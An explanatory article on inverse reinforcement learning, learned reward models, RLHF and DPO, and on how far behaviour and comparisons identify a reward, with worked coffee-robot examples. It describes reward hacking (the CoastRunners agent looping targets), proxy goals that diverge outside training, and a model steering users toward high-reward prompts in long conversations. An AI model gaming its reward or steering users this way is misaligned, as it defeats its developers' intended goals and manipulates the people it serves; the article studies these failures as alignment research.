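# Inverse reinforcement learning, learned reward models and proxy goals in AI systems

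## How does an AI system infer what people want?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers what that person is trying to achieve. The program produces a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, and engineers can then train a second system to maximise the total. Companies that build chatbots use a related method. People compare pairs of answers, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the chatbot is trained on the network's scores. In both methods, the system is trained on an estimate of people's goals inferred from their behaviour, and that estimate can be wrong.

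### Rewards, policies and returns

Both methods build on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state, meaning everything about its situation that affects what can happen next. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action, and the reward function assigns the step a number, its reward. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the system picks its actions. A sequence of steps is called a trajectory, and its return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor below 1 for every step of delay. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

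Suppose a robot carries coffee from the kitchen to a desk. It can cross a rug and arrive in two steps, or go around the rug and arrive in four. It chooses its route only at the start. The reward is 10 for arriving, −3 for stepping on the rug, where coffee may spill, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.9. Crossing the rug has a return of −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6, and going around has a return of 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the best policy is to go around. If the rug penalty were 1 instead of 3, crossing would have a return of 8 and would be the best policy.

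Somebody had to choose the numbers 10 and −3, and choosing rewards is hard for most tasks. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) points out that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images takes a complicated reward function. A hand-written reward also tends to leave out whatever its author took for granted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared, and averaged 20 percent more points than human players without finishing the race.

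### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the usual reinforcement learning problem by seeking the reward function that an agent is maximising, given its optimal behaviour in a known environment. They intended this for teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example and for finding out what a natural system optimises. Two of their three algorithms require the agent's complete policy, and the third works from a limited number of observed trajectories.

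The coffee example is a simple case of this inference. A person carries the cup round the rug. Without a penalty for crossing the rug, crossing would be worth 9 and going round would be worth 7.29, so if the person is behaving optimally, the penalty must be at least 1.71. A penalty of 2 and a penalty of 200 explain the person's choice equally well, and Ng and Russell already treated this ambiguity as the central difficulty.

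This inference depends heavily on the condition "if the person is behaving optimally". To infer aims from actions, a learner needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people's choices depend on what they want. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes three as standard. The oldest assumes that people behave optimally, which fits ordinary people poorly. If the same person crosses the rug one morning in five, both routes are optimal only if the penalty is exactly 1.71, the value at which the person is indifferent between them.

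The second model is Boltzmann rationality. It allows for mistakes and assumes that costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones:

P(action *a* in state *s*) = exp(β Q\*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(*s*, *a*′))

Here Q\*(*s*, *a*) is the return a person can expect from taking action *a* now and acting perfectly afterwards, and the sum runs over all the available actions. β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the behaviour approaches optimality. With a rug penalty of 3 and β = 1, the person goes round 78 percent of the time. A learner can also use the formula to infer the penalty from the person's behaviour. Someone who goes round on four mornings out of five has a rug penalty of about 3.1 if β = 1. Occasional lapses therefore help the learner, since their frequency indicates how much the person minds the rug. The estimate depends on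 β, and the same mornings with β = 2 give a penalty of 2.4.

In the third model, maximum causal entropy, the person maximises the return plus a bonus for unpredictability. At every step the bonus is α times the entropy of the choice, which measures how evenly the person spreads probability over the available actions. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in place of β. However, a Boltzmann-rational person rates each option as if every later step will go perfectly, while a person following maximum causal entropy allows for randomness in later steps. Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a choice between a direct train journey and one that is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. A traveller who allows for missed connections may sensibly take the direct train. The two models agree in the coffee example because the first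 step determines the outcome.

Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the person's own choices, given what the person knows at the time. Gleave and Toyer explain that a bonus for the entropy of the whole trajectory would also reward actions with uncertain outcomes, and so would favour gambling.

Economists arrived at nearly the same mathematics from a different assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of choices. Economists in that field assume that people choose the best option, but based on facts the observer cannot see. Under this assumption, the person who crossed the rug one morning made no mistake and was perhaps late for a meeting. Mistakes and unseen facts can produce the same choice probabilities, so a good fit to the data does not show which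 explanation is true.

A program fits such a model by repeated correction. In the version that Gleave and Toyer set out, the programmer chooses some features, such as time taken and steps on the rug, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The program starts from arbitrary weights, computes the maximum causal entropy policy for those weights, and compares how often that policy meets each feature with how often the demonstrator did. If the policy crosses the rug more often than the demonstrator did, the program lowers the weight on the rug. It repeats this until the frequencies match. The policy then receives the same true reward as the demonstrator, provided that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. Later methods replace the weighted sum with a neural network.

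IRL works at scale. Google researchers fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, which Rawat and Rust describe as the largest published application of IRL. The model captured how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Such success is easier to achieve than it may look. Skalse and Abate note that a developer who wants to imitate behaviour can use any inferred reward that helps, but one who wants to know people's actual intentions needs a reward that matches them.

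### Comparisons as evidence

A demonstration requires somebody who can do the task. Few people can steer a robot with dozens of joints through a backflip, but most can recognise a good one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers both demonstrations and comparisons between two clips. They treat any piece of human behaviour as a choice from a set of options, and assume that the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with the reward of the robot behaviour it corresponds to. The set contains the two clips for a comparison, and every trajectory the person could have performed for a demonstration. Switching a robot off is also a choice,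 because the person prefers the trajectory in which the robot stops to the one in which it carries on.

The coffee example has only two routes, so seeing the person take the longer one gives a learner the same evidence as seeing them pick it after watching recordings of both. A learner that assumes β = 1 might start by treating two hypotheses as equally likely, a rug penalty of 3 and no penalty. The person then goes round the rug, a choice with a probability of 78 percent under the first hypothesis and 15 percent under the second. By Bayes' rule, the learner's confidence in the penalty rises from 50 to 84 percent. A second such choice raises it to 96 percent.

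Where more than two routes exist, a demonstration usually rules out more reward functions than a comparison does, because the person passed over many alternatives at once. But Jeon and colleagues point out that the learner has to guess which alternatives the person had in mind, and a wrong guess distorts the inferred reward. In a comparison, the learner knows the alternatives because the person was shown them.

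For two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn paired comparisons into scores:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*(A)) / (exp(*r*(A)) + exp(*r*(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

The probability that people choose A over B depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, people choose A half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 88 percent. Adding 5 to every reward changes none of these figures, so the zero point of a reward model has no meaning. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Under the plain formula, the error rate approaches zero as the gap widens, but real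 raters sometimes press the wrong button, so the researchers assumed that one response in ten was random. Under that assumption, no clip can be expected to win more than 95 percent of its comparisons.

The training procedure ran three processes at once. The policy acted in the environment and learned from the current reward estimate, people compared clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward network updated to fit all the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips, a task with no obvious reward function.

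### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

When applied to language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The prompt is the state, and the complete answer is the action. Most methods treat each prompt as a separate task with a single step, so no discounting is needed. To make the starting model, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and usually fine-tune it on good answers written by people so that it follows instructions.

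The first step is to collect comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked who was president of South Africa, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, but the label does not record whether that was because of the name, the caution or the fuller reply.

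Next, developers fit the reward model. They typically take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. Then they adjust the network by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the collected labels as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice, training minimises a loss to which each pair contributes the negative logarithm of its label's probability. A pair contributes 0.31 if the network scores the preferred answer 1 point above the other, but 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below, in which case the pair has a larger effect on the parameters.

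In the last step the language model itself becomes the policy, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to maximise

average reward-model score − τ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of the starting model, and τ controls how large the penalty for drifting is. If the policy makes an answer ten times more likely than it was at the start and τ = 0.1, the penalty on that answer is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It preserves variety in the answers, and it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, since a policy that moves far away can produce poor answers that still score highly. Many developers have used proximal policy optimisation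 (PPO) for this step, an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in any one update.

This objective has an exact solution, a policy that multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. With τ = 0.1, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000. People choosing between those answers pick the higher-reward one 73 percent of the time, but a fully trained policy that initially gave both answers equal probability would almost always pick it. Training can therefore turn a small difference in inferred reward into a near-certain choice, whether or not the difference reflects something people care about.

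Rafailov and colleagues used the same solution to remove a stage from the process. They rearranged it to express the reward of an answer as τ times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's new and original probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Developers can therefore skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly until its probability ratios predict the human choices. The method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), matched or beat PPO in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters. DPO still infers what people want from the same comparisons, under the same assumption about how people choose. The trained policy contains an implicit reward function, which researchers can calculate from the probability ratios.

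Laboratories in 2025 and 2026 also use graders other than human-preference models, and Liu and colleagues describe two. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model compares the answers. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early version, has a model judge pairs of answers against a written list of principles. AI labels cost far less than human ones and give similar results on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue, but any bias in the judging model passes into the reward, and many developers keep some human labels as an anchor. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code runs as it should. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 this way. A checker makes few random errors and involves no inference about preferences. But it is a hand-written reward and has the boat-race problem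 again, because it covers correctness on the tasks it can check and leaves out safety, tone and helpfulness. Liu and colleagues therefore see verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback.

### From intended goal to pursued goal

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe the appeal of a learned reward as a division of labour. The reward model learns what to achieve, the policy learns how to achieve it, and developers can ask separately whether each has come out right. That gives three things to compare: the intended goal, the inferred reward and the trained behaviour. A fourth is the goal that the trained system pursues, which its behaviour in training may not reveal. The chain runs

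intended goal → inferred reward → trained behaviour → pursued goal

and an error can enter at each arrow.

The coffee robot can go wrong at all three. Perhaps the person walks round the rug because a cat sleeps there. The learner infers a penalty for touching the rug, which fits every observation but leaves out the cat. Next, suppose the penalty is correct in the cases it covers, but with enough training the robot finds that it can spend one step rolling up the rug and then walk straight through. That takes three steps, earns 8.1 and beats both routes the person considered. Finally, suppose the trained robot does go round the rug. It may have learned to keep off rugs or to stay close to the wall, since both goals lead to the same steps in this flat. If it learned to stay close to the wall, it has a proxy goal, one that agrees with the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere.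 In a flat where the rug lies along the wall, the robot would carry the coffee straight across it. Its goal fidelity, meaning how closely the goal it pursues matches the intended one, is therefore lower than its behaviour in training suggests.

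## How much of a reward does behaviour reveal?

Even an observer who watched someone forever, and knew exactly how that person's choices depend on what they want, could not work out the person's reward function, because several reward functions would produce the same behaviour. Researchers call this partial identifiability. Ng and Russell pointed to the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same return, so every policy is optimal, including the one the person follows. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that further experiments do not help, since a zero reward also fits whatever the person does next.

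Ng and Russell's algebra shows how loosely optimal behaviour constrains the reward. When rewards depend only on the state, a policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action *a*,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the rewards of the states, γ is the discount factor, and P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the person's policy and under action *a*. The left side is what the person would lose, in each state, by taking action *a* once and then returning to the policy. The inequalities allow a region of possible rewards instead of a single one, and a reward of zero in every state always satisfies them. A learner has to pick from the region by a rule that does not come from the data. Ng and Russell reasonably favoured rewards that make the observed actions better than the alternatives by a wide margin and that are zero in most states.

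Noisy choices narrow the region. A Boltzmann-rational person with a zero reward would choose at random, so an observer who sees someone go round the rug on 78 percent of mornings can rule that reward out. Many others remain, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain why by counting. With *n* states and *k* actions, a reward for each action in each state consists of *n* × *k* numbers. The policy supplies only *n* × (*k* − 1), because the probabilities in each state have to sum to 1. One number per state stays free. For a person who follows maximum causal entropy with weight α, Cao and colleagues proved that the reward

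f(*s*, *a*) = α log π(*a* | *s*) + v(*s*) − γ E[v(*s*′)]

reproduces the observed policy π for any function v at all. Here *s*′ is the next state, E is the average over where the action might lead, and v(*s*) is the value of a state, meaning what the person expects to gain from there onwards.

Setting v to zero everywhere describes a person with no interest in the future. In the coffee example, with α = 1, this gives a reward of −0.24 for setting off round the rug, −1.53 for setting off across it, and 0 for delivering the coffee. These rewards predict the person's choices perfectly. A choice shows which option is worth more in total, but not how much of that total comes immediately.

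### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Skalse and Abate describe the ambiguity as a set of operations that change the reward function without changing the behaviour. The simplest is positive scaling. Multiplying every reward by 100 is like counting in cents instead of dollars, so the best policy stays the same.

Potential shaping moves reward from one step to another. It gives every state a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and replaces the reward with

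R′(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The reward for each step gains the discounted potential of the next state and loses the potential of the current state. Along a trajectory, each step subtracts what the previous step added, so everything cancels except the potential of the starting state. Every trajectory from that state therefore loses the same amount, and their ranking does not change. If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.

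If the rug in the coffee example has a potential of 5 and every other place has a potential of 0, stepping onto the rug now earns −3 + 0.9 × 5 = 1.5, and reaching the desk from the rug earns 10 − 5 = 5. Crossing the rug still returns 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6, and going round it still returns 7.29. So someone who dislikes the rug behaves exactly like someone who enjoys stepping on it but then gets less reward from delivering the coffee.

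Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in a task that never ends, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can in a task that ends. In the coffee example, subtracting 2 from the reward at every step affects the long route four times and lowers its return to 0.41, while crossing is worth 2.2.

Next-state redistribution is any change to the reward that preserves the expected reward of each action in each state. It arises when the reward depends on where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal chance. A reward of 1 for A and 0 for B gives an expected reward of 0.5, and so does a reward of 0.5 for either. A person would make the same decision about whether to take the action in both cases. Redistribution also includes any change to the reward for steps that never happen.

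How much ambiguity remains depends on the behavioural model. Skalse and Abate proved that Boltzmann-rational behaviour leaves only shaping and redistribution undetermined, and that the same holds for maximum causal entropy. Both models determine the reward's scale if the learner knows β or α, because larger rewards make mistakes rarer. Optimal behaviour reveals much less, because the reward can change in any way, including in scale, that keeps the same actions best. This is why rug penalties of 2 and 200 explained the person's route equally well.

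Most of this ambiguity is harmless to a developer who uses the reward in the environment where the person acted. Skalse and Abate showed that two reward functions rank all policies in that environment in the same order exactly when they differ only by scaling, shaping and redistribution. Noisy behaviour of the assumed kind therefore reveals the whole ranking. Optimal behaviour reveals only which policies are best, and training does not always find the best policy. Suppose the coffee robot fails to learn the long route and must choose between crossing the rug and staying in the kitchen, which earns 0. Crossing earns 7 if the penalty is 2, and −191 if it is 200.

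### Using the reward in a new environment

Often, though, people infer a reward to predict or produce behaviour in conditions nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust give an example from Denmark, which has long taxed new cars heavily and seldom changed the rate, so past data could not show what a lower tax would do. Economists used car owners' behaviour under the high tax to estimate their preferences, then computed how owners would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Such a forecast is useful only if the inferred preferences still hold under the new taxes.

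Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under any dynamics, meaning any probabilities of moving from one state to another, as long as the discount factor stays the same. This is because the potentials cancel along every trajectory, however likely it is. If the discount factor changes, they no longer cancel. At γ = 0.8, the original coffee reward makes crossing worth 5 and going round worth 5.12. The shaped reward makes crossing worth 1.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.5, so a robot trained on it would walk over the rug.

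Redistributing reward between outcomes is harmful once the dynamics change. Suppose the action that used to lead to A or B now always leads to B, and the person only cares about A, so the action is now worthless to them. A system that learned a reward of 0.5 for either outcome would still choose it over a safe alternative worth 0.3. A reward of −9 for A and 10 for B fits the old behaviour just as well, and a system that learned it would pursue B much more strongly.

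Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that this error has no limit. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, redistribution can give an action any expected reward without affecting behaviour in the old environment. The change in dynamics need not be large. Skalse and Abate describe a robot on a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to land directly right, up and right, or down and right. A reward of 1 for each landing has the same average as a reward of −1 for the direct one and 2 for each diagonal. With matching values for the other directions, the two rewards produce identical behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the robot goes right under one reward and left under the other.

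A reward attached to actions can fail in the same way. A robot might be trained on a reward of −0.24 for going the long way round and −1.53 for crossing. If someone then blocks the long route, the robot will still set off down it, because the reward doesn't depend on reaching the desk.

These worst-case results show that behaviour alone guarantees nothing in a new environment, although a learner may still happen to pick a good reward from the many that fit the behaviour. Skalse and Abate discuss learners that prefer simple or sparse rewards. Such learners can do well when the true reward is likely to be simple too, but their predictions then depend on that assumption as well as on the data.

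### What comparisons of trajectories determine

Comparisons avoid the problem with A and B, because a rater who watches a whole trajectory sees which outcome occurred. Skalse and colleagues analysed an ideal case in which a person compares every pair of possible trajectories, many times over, and chooses according to the Boltzmann formula. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give the short proof that these choices determine the return of every trajectory up to a single constant. An observer who knows the probability *p* of choosing trajectory 1 over trajectory 2 can run the formula backwards to find the difference between their returns:

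G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

If people prefer going round to crossing in 78.4 percent of comparisons and β = 1, the difference between the two returns is ln(0.784 / 0.216) = 1.29, which matches 7.29 − 6. An observer who knows all the differences lacks only the overall level of the returns. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which policy is best, so the comparisons also determine the optimal policy.

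Comparisons do not determine the reward for each step. Stepping on the rug could still earn −3 or 1.5, since both versions give the same returns. Comparisons also give no information about steps that cannot occur in the environment where people made the comparisons. But they separate A from B, so the learned reward remains valid under new dynamics, as long as the discount factor stays the same and the new environment allows no steps that were impossible before.

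The theorem requires people's errors to follow the Boltzmann formula exactly, since only the frequency of errors shows the size of a preference. Skalse and colleagues point out that a flawless rater therefore reveals less than a fallible one. If a rater always prefers A to B and B to C, we learn the order but not whether getting B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C. If the rater instead picks A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 88 percent of the time, then with β = 1 the reward gaps are about 1 and 2. If C is worth 0, then B is worth 2 and the coin toss is worth 1.5, so B is better.

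Estimating such percentages takes repeated judgements of the same pair, and the theorem assumes unlimited data on all pairs. It also assumes that β is the same for every comparison. If β is constant but unknown, the scale of the returns is also uncertain, but this does not affect the optimal policy. Finally, the theorem assumes that raters see everything that happened. Lang and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail when raters see only part of it.

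Raters usually compare a language model's answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so the learned reward has an unknown constant for each prompt. If r(*x*, *y*) is the reward for answer *y* to prompt *x*, then r(*x*, *y*) + c(*x*) fits the comparisons equally well for any function c. A prompt-only term like this also cancels in the derivation of direct preference optimisation. When each prompt is a separate task, these constants are harmless, because the model cannot choose its prompt and c(*x*) adds the same amount to every answer.

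Because of these constants, an answer that scores 4 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 2 on another. The constants could also matter in long conversations, where the model's answers influence what the user writes next. If developers train on the sum of the scores over several turns, the model can raise that sum by steering the user towards prompts with high constants, and comparisons within a prompt give no information about what those constants should be.

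### Learning from several environments

An observer who has only demonstrations can learn more by watching how people behave when their circumstances change. Amin and Singh accept that no experiment can rule out a zero reward or fix the scale and zero point, and ask whether experiments can settle everything else. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may value only *x*, or it may also value another square, *y*, that lies on some of the shortest paths. The observer can tell which by moving the walls. If the agent heads for *y* whenever *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most 4, the observer learns that *y* has value and roughly how it compares with *x*.

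Amin and Singh proved that an experimenter with complete control over the dynamics can recover any reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and zero point, unless it is the same everywhere. The procedure has two stages:

- The experimenter sorts the states into pairs and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in the pair. The agent's choice shows which of the two it values more. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar search finds the worst state.
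- For each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to either the best or the worst state. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which places the state on a scale from worst to best. This too works for all states at once.

The number of experiments grows only logarithmically with the number of states and the required precision. For 100 states and an accuracy of 1 percent of the range, about 20 experiments are enough.

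Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also ran simulations in which the experimenter could only place walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried 100 mazes one at a time, with several settings of Ng and Russell's selection rule, and even the best combination of maze and setting misjudged the reward of some square by more than 5. They also proposed choosing a series of mazes by picking whichever is expected to rule out the most rewards in the worst case, and proved that this needs only slightly more experiments than the best possible strategy.

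When behaviour is noisy, observing it in two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues consider two maximum causal entropy agents with the same reward but different discount factors or dynamics. Each agent's policy gives a formula for the reward that contains that agent's unknown state values. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every action in every state, and if the actions are varied enough, these equations determine the reward up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) expresses the condition in terms of shaping, requiring that only trivial potentials fit both environments.

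In the coffee example, the original and shaped rewards predict the same behaviour for a person with a discount factor of 0.9. For a more impatient person, with a discount factor of 0.8 and β = 1, the original reward predicts going round 53 percent of the time and the shaped reward predicts 41 percent. An observer who watches both people for long enough can therefore reject one of the rewards. Cao and colleagues also proved that a known deadline can have a similar effect, even with one person and one environment. As the deadline approaches, there is less future left to influence the person's choices, so the immediate rewards become easier to isolate.

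Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test a computer can run. For each action *a*, they write the matrices I − γ₁T¹ₐ and I − γ₂T²ₐ side by side, where T¹ₐ and T²ₐ hold the transition probabilities in the two environments, and they stack the results for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2*n* − 1, where *n* is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations for the 2*n* unknown state values, and the one missing equation corresponds to the constant. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, so the reward was identifiable up to a constant in every one. In a 100-square grid, they recovered the reward from two experts who differed only in how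 often their moves went astray, and again from two who differed only in their discount factors.

Rolland and colleagues proved that in any environment with an exogenous variable, some rewards remain hidden however many experts an observer watches. An exogenous variable, such as the weather or the stock market, changes regardless of what the agent or the rest of the environment does. For example, an observer can't tell from a person's choices whether they enjoy sunny days, because no action brings more of them.

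Predicting behaviour in a new environment does not require fully identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that every reward consistent with the observed experts leads to optimal behaviour in the new environment if and only if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In their test on a grid where wind pushes the agent, the reward was not identifiable, but four experts who had faced different winds were enough to train an optimal agent for new wind conditions. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 needed for identification, yet data from two levels of economic volatility were enough to predict investment at a much higher volatility. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), they could recover it exactly.

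If the environments are nearly alike, the equations these methods use are almost redundant, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. The proofs of Cao and Rolland assume that an action in a given state has the same expected reward in both environments. The assumption fails for the action leading to A or B, because its expected reward falls from 0.5 to 0 when it always leads to B. Amin and Singh avoid this problem by attaching rewards to the states that the agent reaches.

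All three approaches also require the reward to stay the same from one environment to the next. This is doubtful for two people, since someone more patient may well want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching a single expert adapt as the environment changes, so the observer need not assume that two people share a goal. The observer must still know how the expert's choices depend on the reward, and behaviour alone cannot reveal both the reward and how rationally a person pursues it.

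## What happens when the model of the human is wrong?

A learner needs a model of how people's choices depend on what they want, and no learner has an exact one. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of this relationship would settle many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. The three standard behavioural models all in effect assume that people are optimal apart from some noise, and AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) concludes that these models are wrong in most situations. People's mistakes also tend to be systematic, such as overestimating their control over chance events and giving too much weight to the near future. Researchers call the mismatch between the assumed model and real behaviour misspecification.

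Suppose the person carrying the coffee is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5 instead of 0.9, so the distant desk counts for less. Their rug penalty is still 3. Crossing is worth −3 + 0.5 × 10 = 2, and going round is worth 0.5³ × 10 = 1.25, so with β = 1 they cross on 68 percent of mornings. To fit this behaviour, a learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 has to estimate the penalty at 0.96. A robot trained on that estimate walks over the rug every time. With more mornings of data, the learner would only become more confident in 0.96, even though the true penalty is 3.

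*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives a similar example on a grid of slippery ice. A simulated person who plans at most four moves ahead walks to the nearer of two rewards because the other is more than four moves away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers that the distant reward cannot be much larger than the near one, however large it really is.

### Inferring the biases along with the reward

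*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour does not contain enough information for a learner to correct a wrong model of a person by working out their biases and reward together. In the paper, a planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner must find a planner p and a reward R that together produce the observed policy π, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so no further observation could help.

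Their argument begins with the fact that any reward function R is compatible with the human's policy π, because some planner turns R into π. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π. Without an assumption about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. An earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows how badly a robot could do without knowing the reward function. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose under any reward function.

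One of the alternatives is the exact opposite of the truth. For any planner p, define an anti-rational counterpart by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so the reversed planner with the reversed reward produces the same behaviour as the original pair. In the coffee example, a rational person goes round because 7.29 is more than 6. With the signs reversed, going round is worth −7.29 and crossing is worth −6. A person who always picks the worst option also goes round. But a robot trained to maximise the reversed reward would keep the coffee away from the desk.

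When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are close to the simplest that fit the person's behaviour. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the person's policy. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A short addition to a program for the person's policy is enough to produce either pair. No pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy, because applying its planner to its reward produces the policy.

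Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is more complex than these. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true account of the person would have to specify how much of each price is bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change their mind. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem of the reversed pair remains even if it is false.

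Other definitions of simplicity do not solve the problem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character, but only if they already knew the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann show that penalising slow programs leaves absurd pairs among the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude those pairs, but it would still allow the reversed pair if it allowed the true one.

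Yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", which they did not learn from observation. The researchers hope that a small number of these assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

In the coffee example, if the learner assumes that people do better than chance at getting what they want, it can rule out the reversed pair and the reward of zero, but not the possibility that the person simply wants to perform the actions they perform. It can rule that out too if it also assumes that people care about outcomes and not about the actions themselves. Even with both assumptions, the learner still can't distinguish a short-sighted person with a rug penalty of 3 from a far-sighted person with a penalty of 0.96. It could do so by watching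 the person in flats with routes of other lengths, provided it also assumes that people discount at a constant rate.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a harder example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens, which is unlikely, but he is playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want his money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because of his confidence. These two rewards are exact opposites, and Alice is rational under both, so assuming that she is rational isn't enough to determine which one she has.

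Looking inside Alice's decision procedure might show which version is right, since one estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know which parts of her brain represent which estimate. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that in practice an observer could wait until Alice knows what Bob holds. Even then, the observer has to assume that she is still trying to get what she wants. Modest assumptions can therefore decide between the two versions, but the learner has to get those assumptions from somewhere other than behaviour and cannot fully check them against it.

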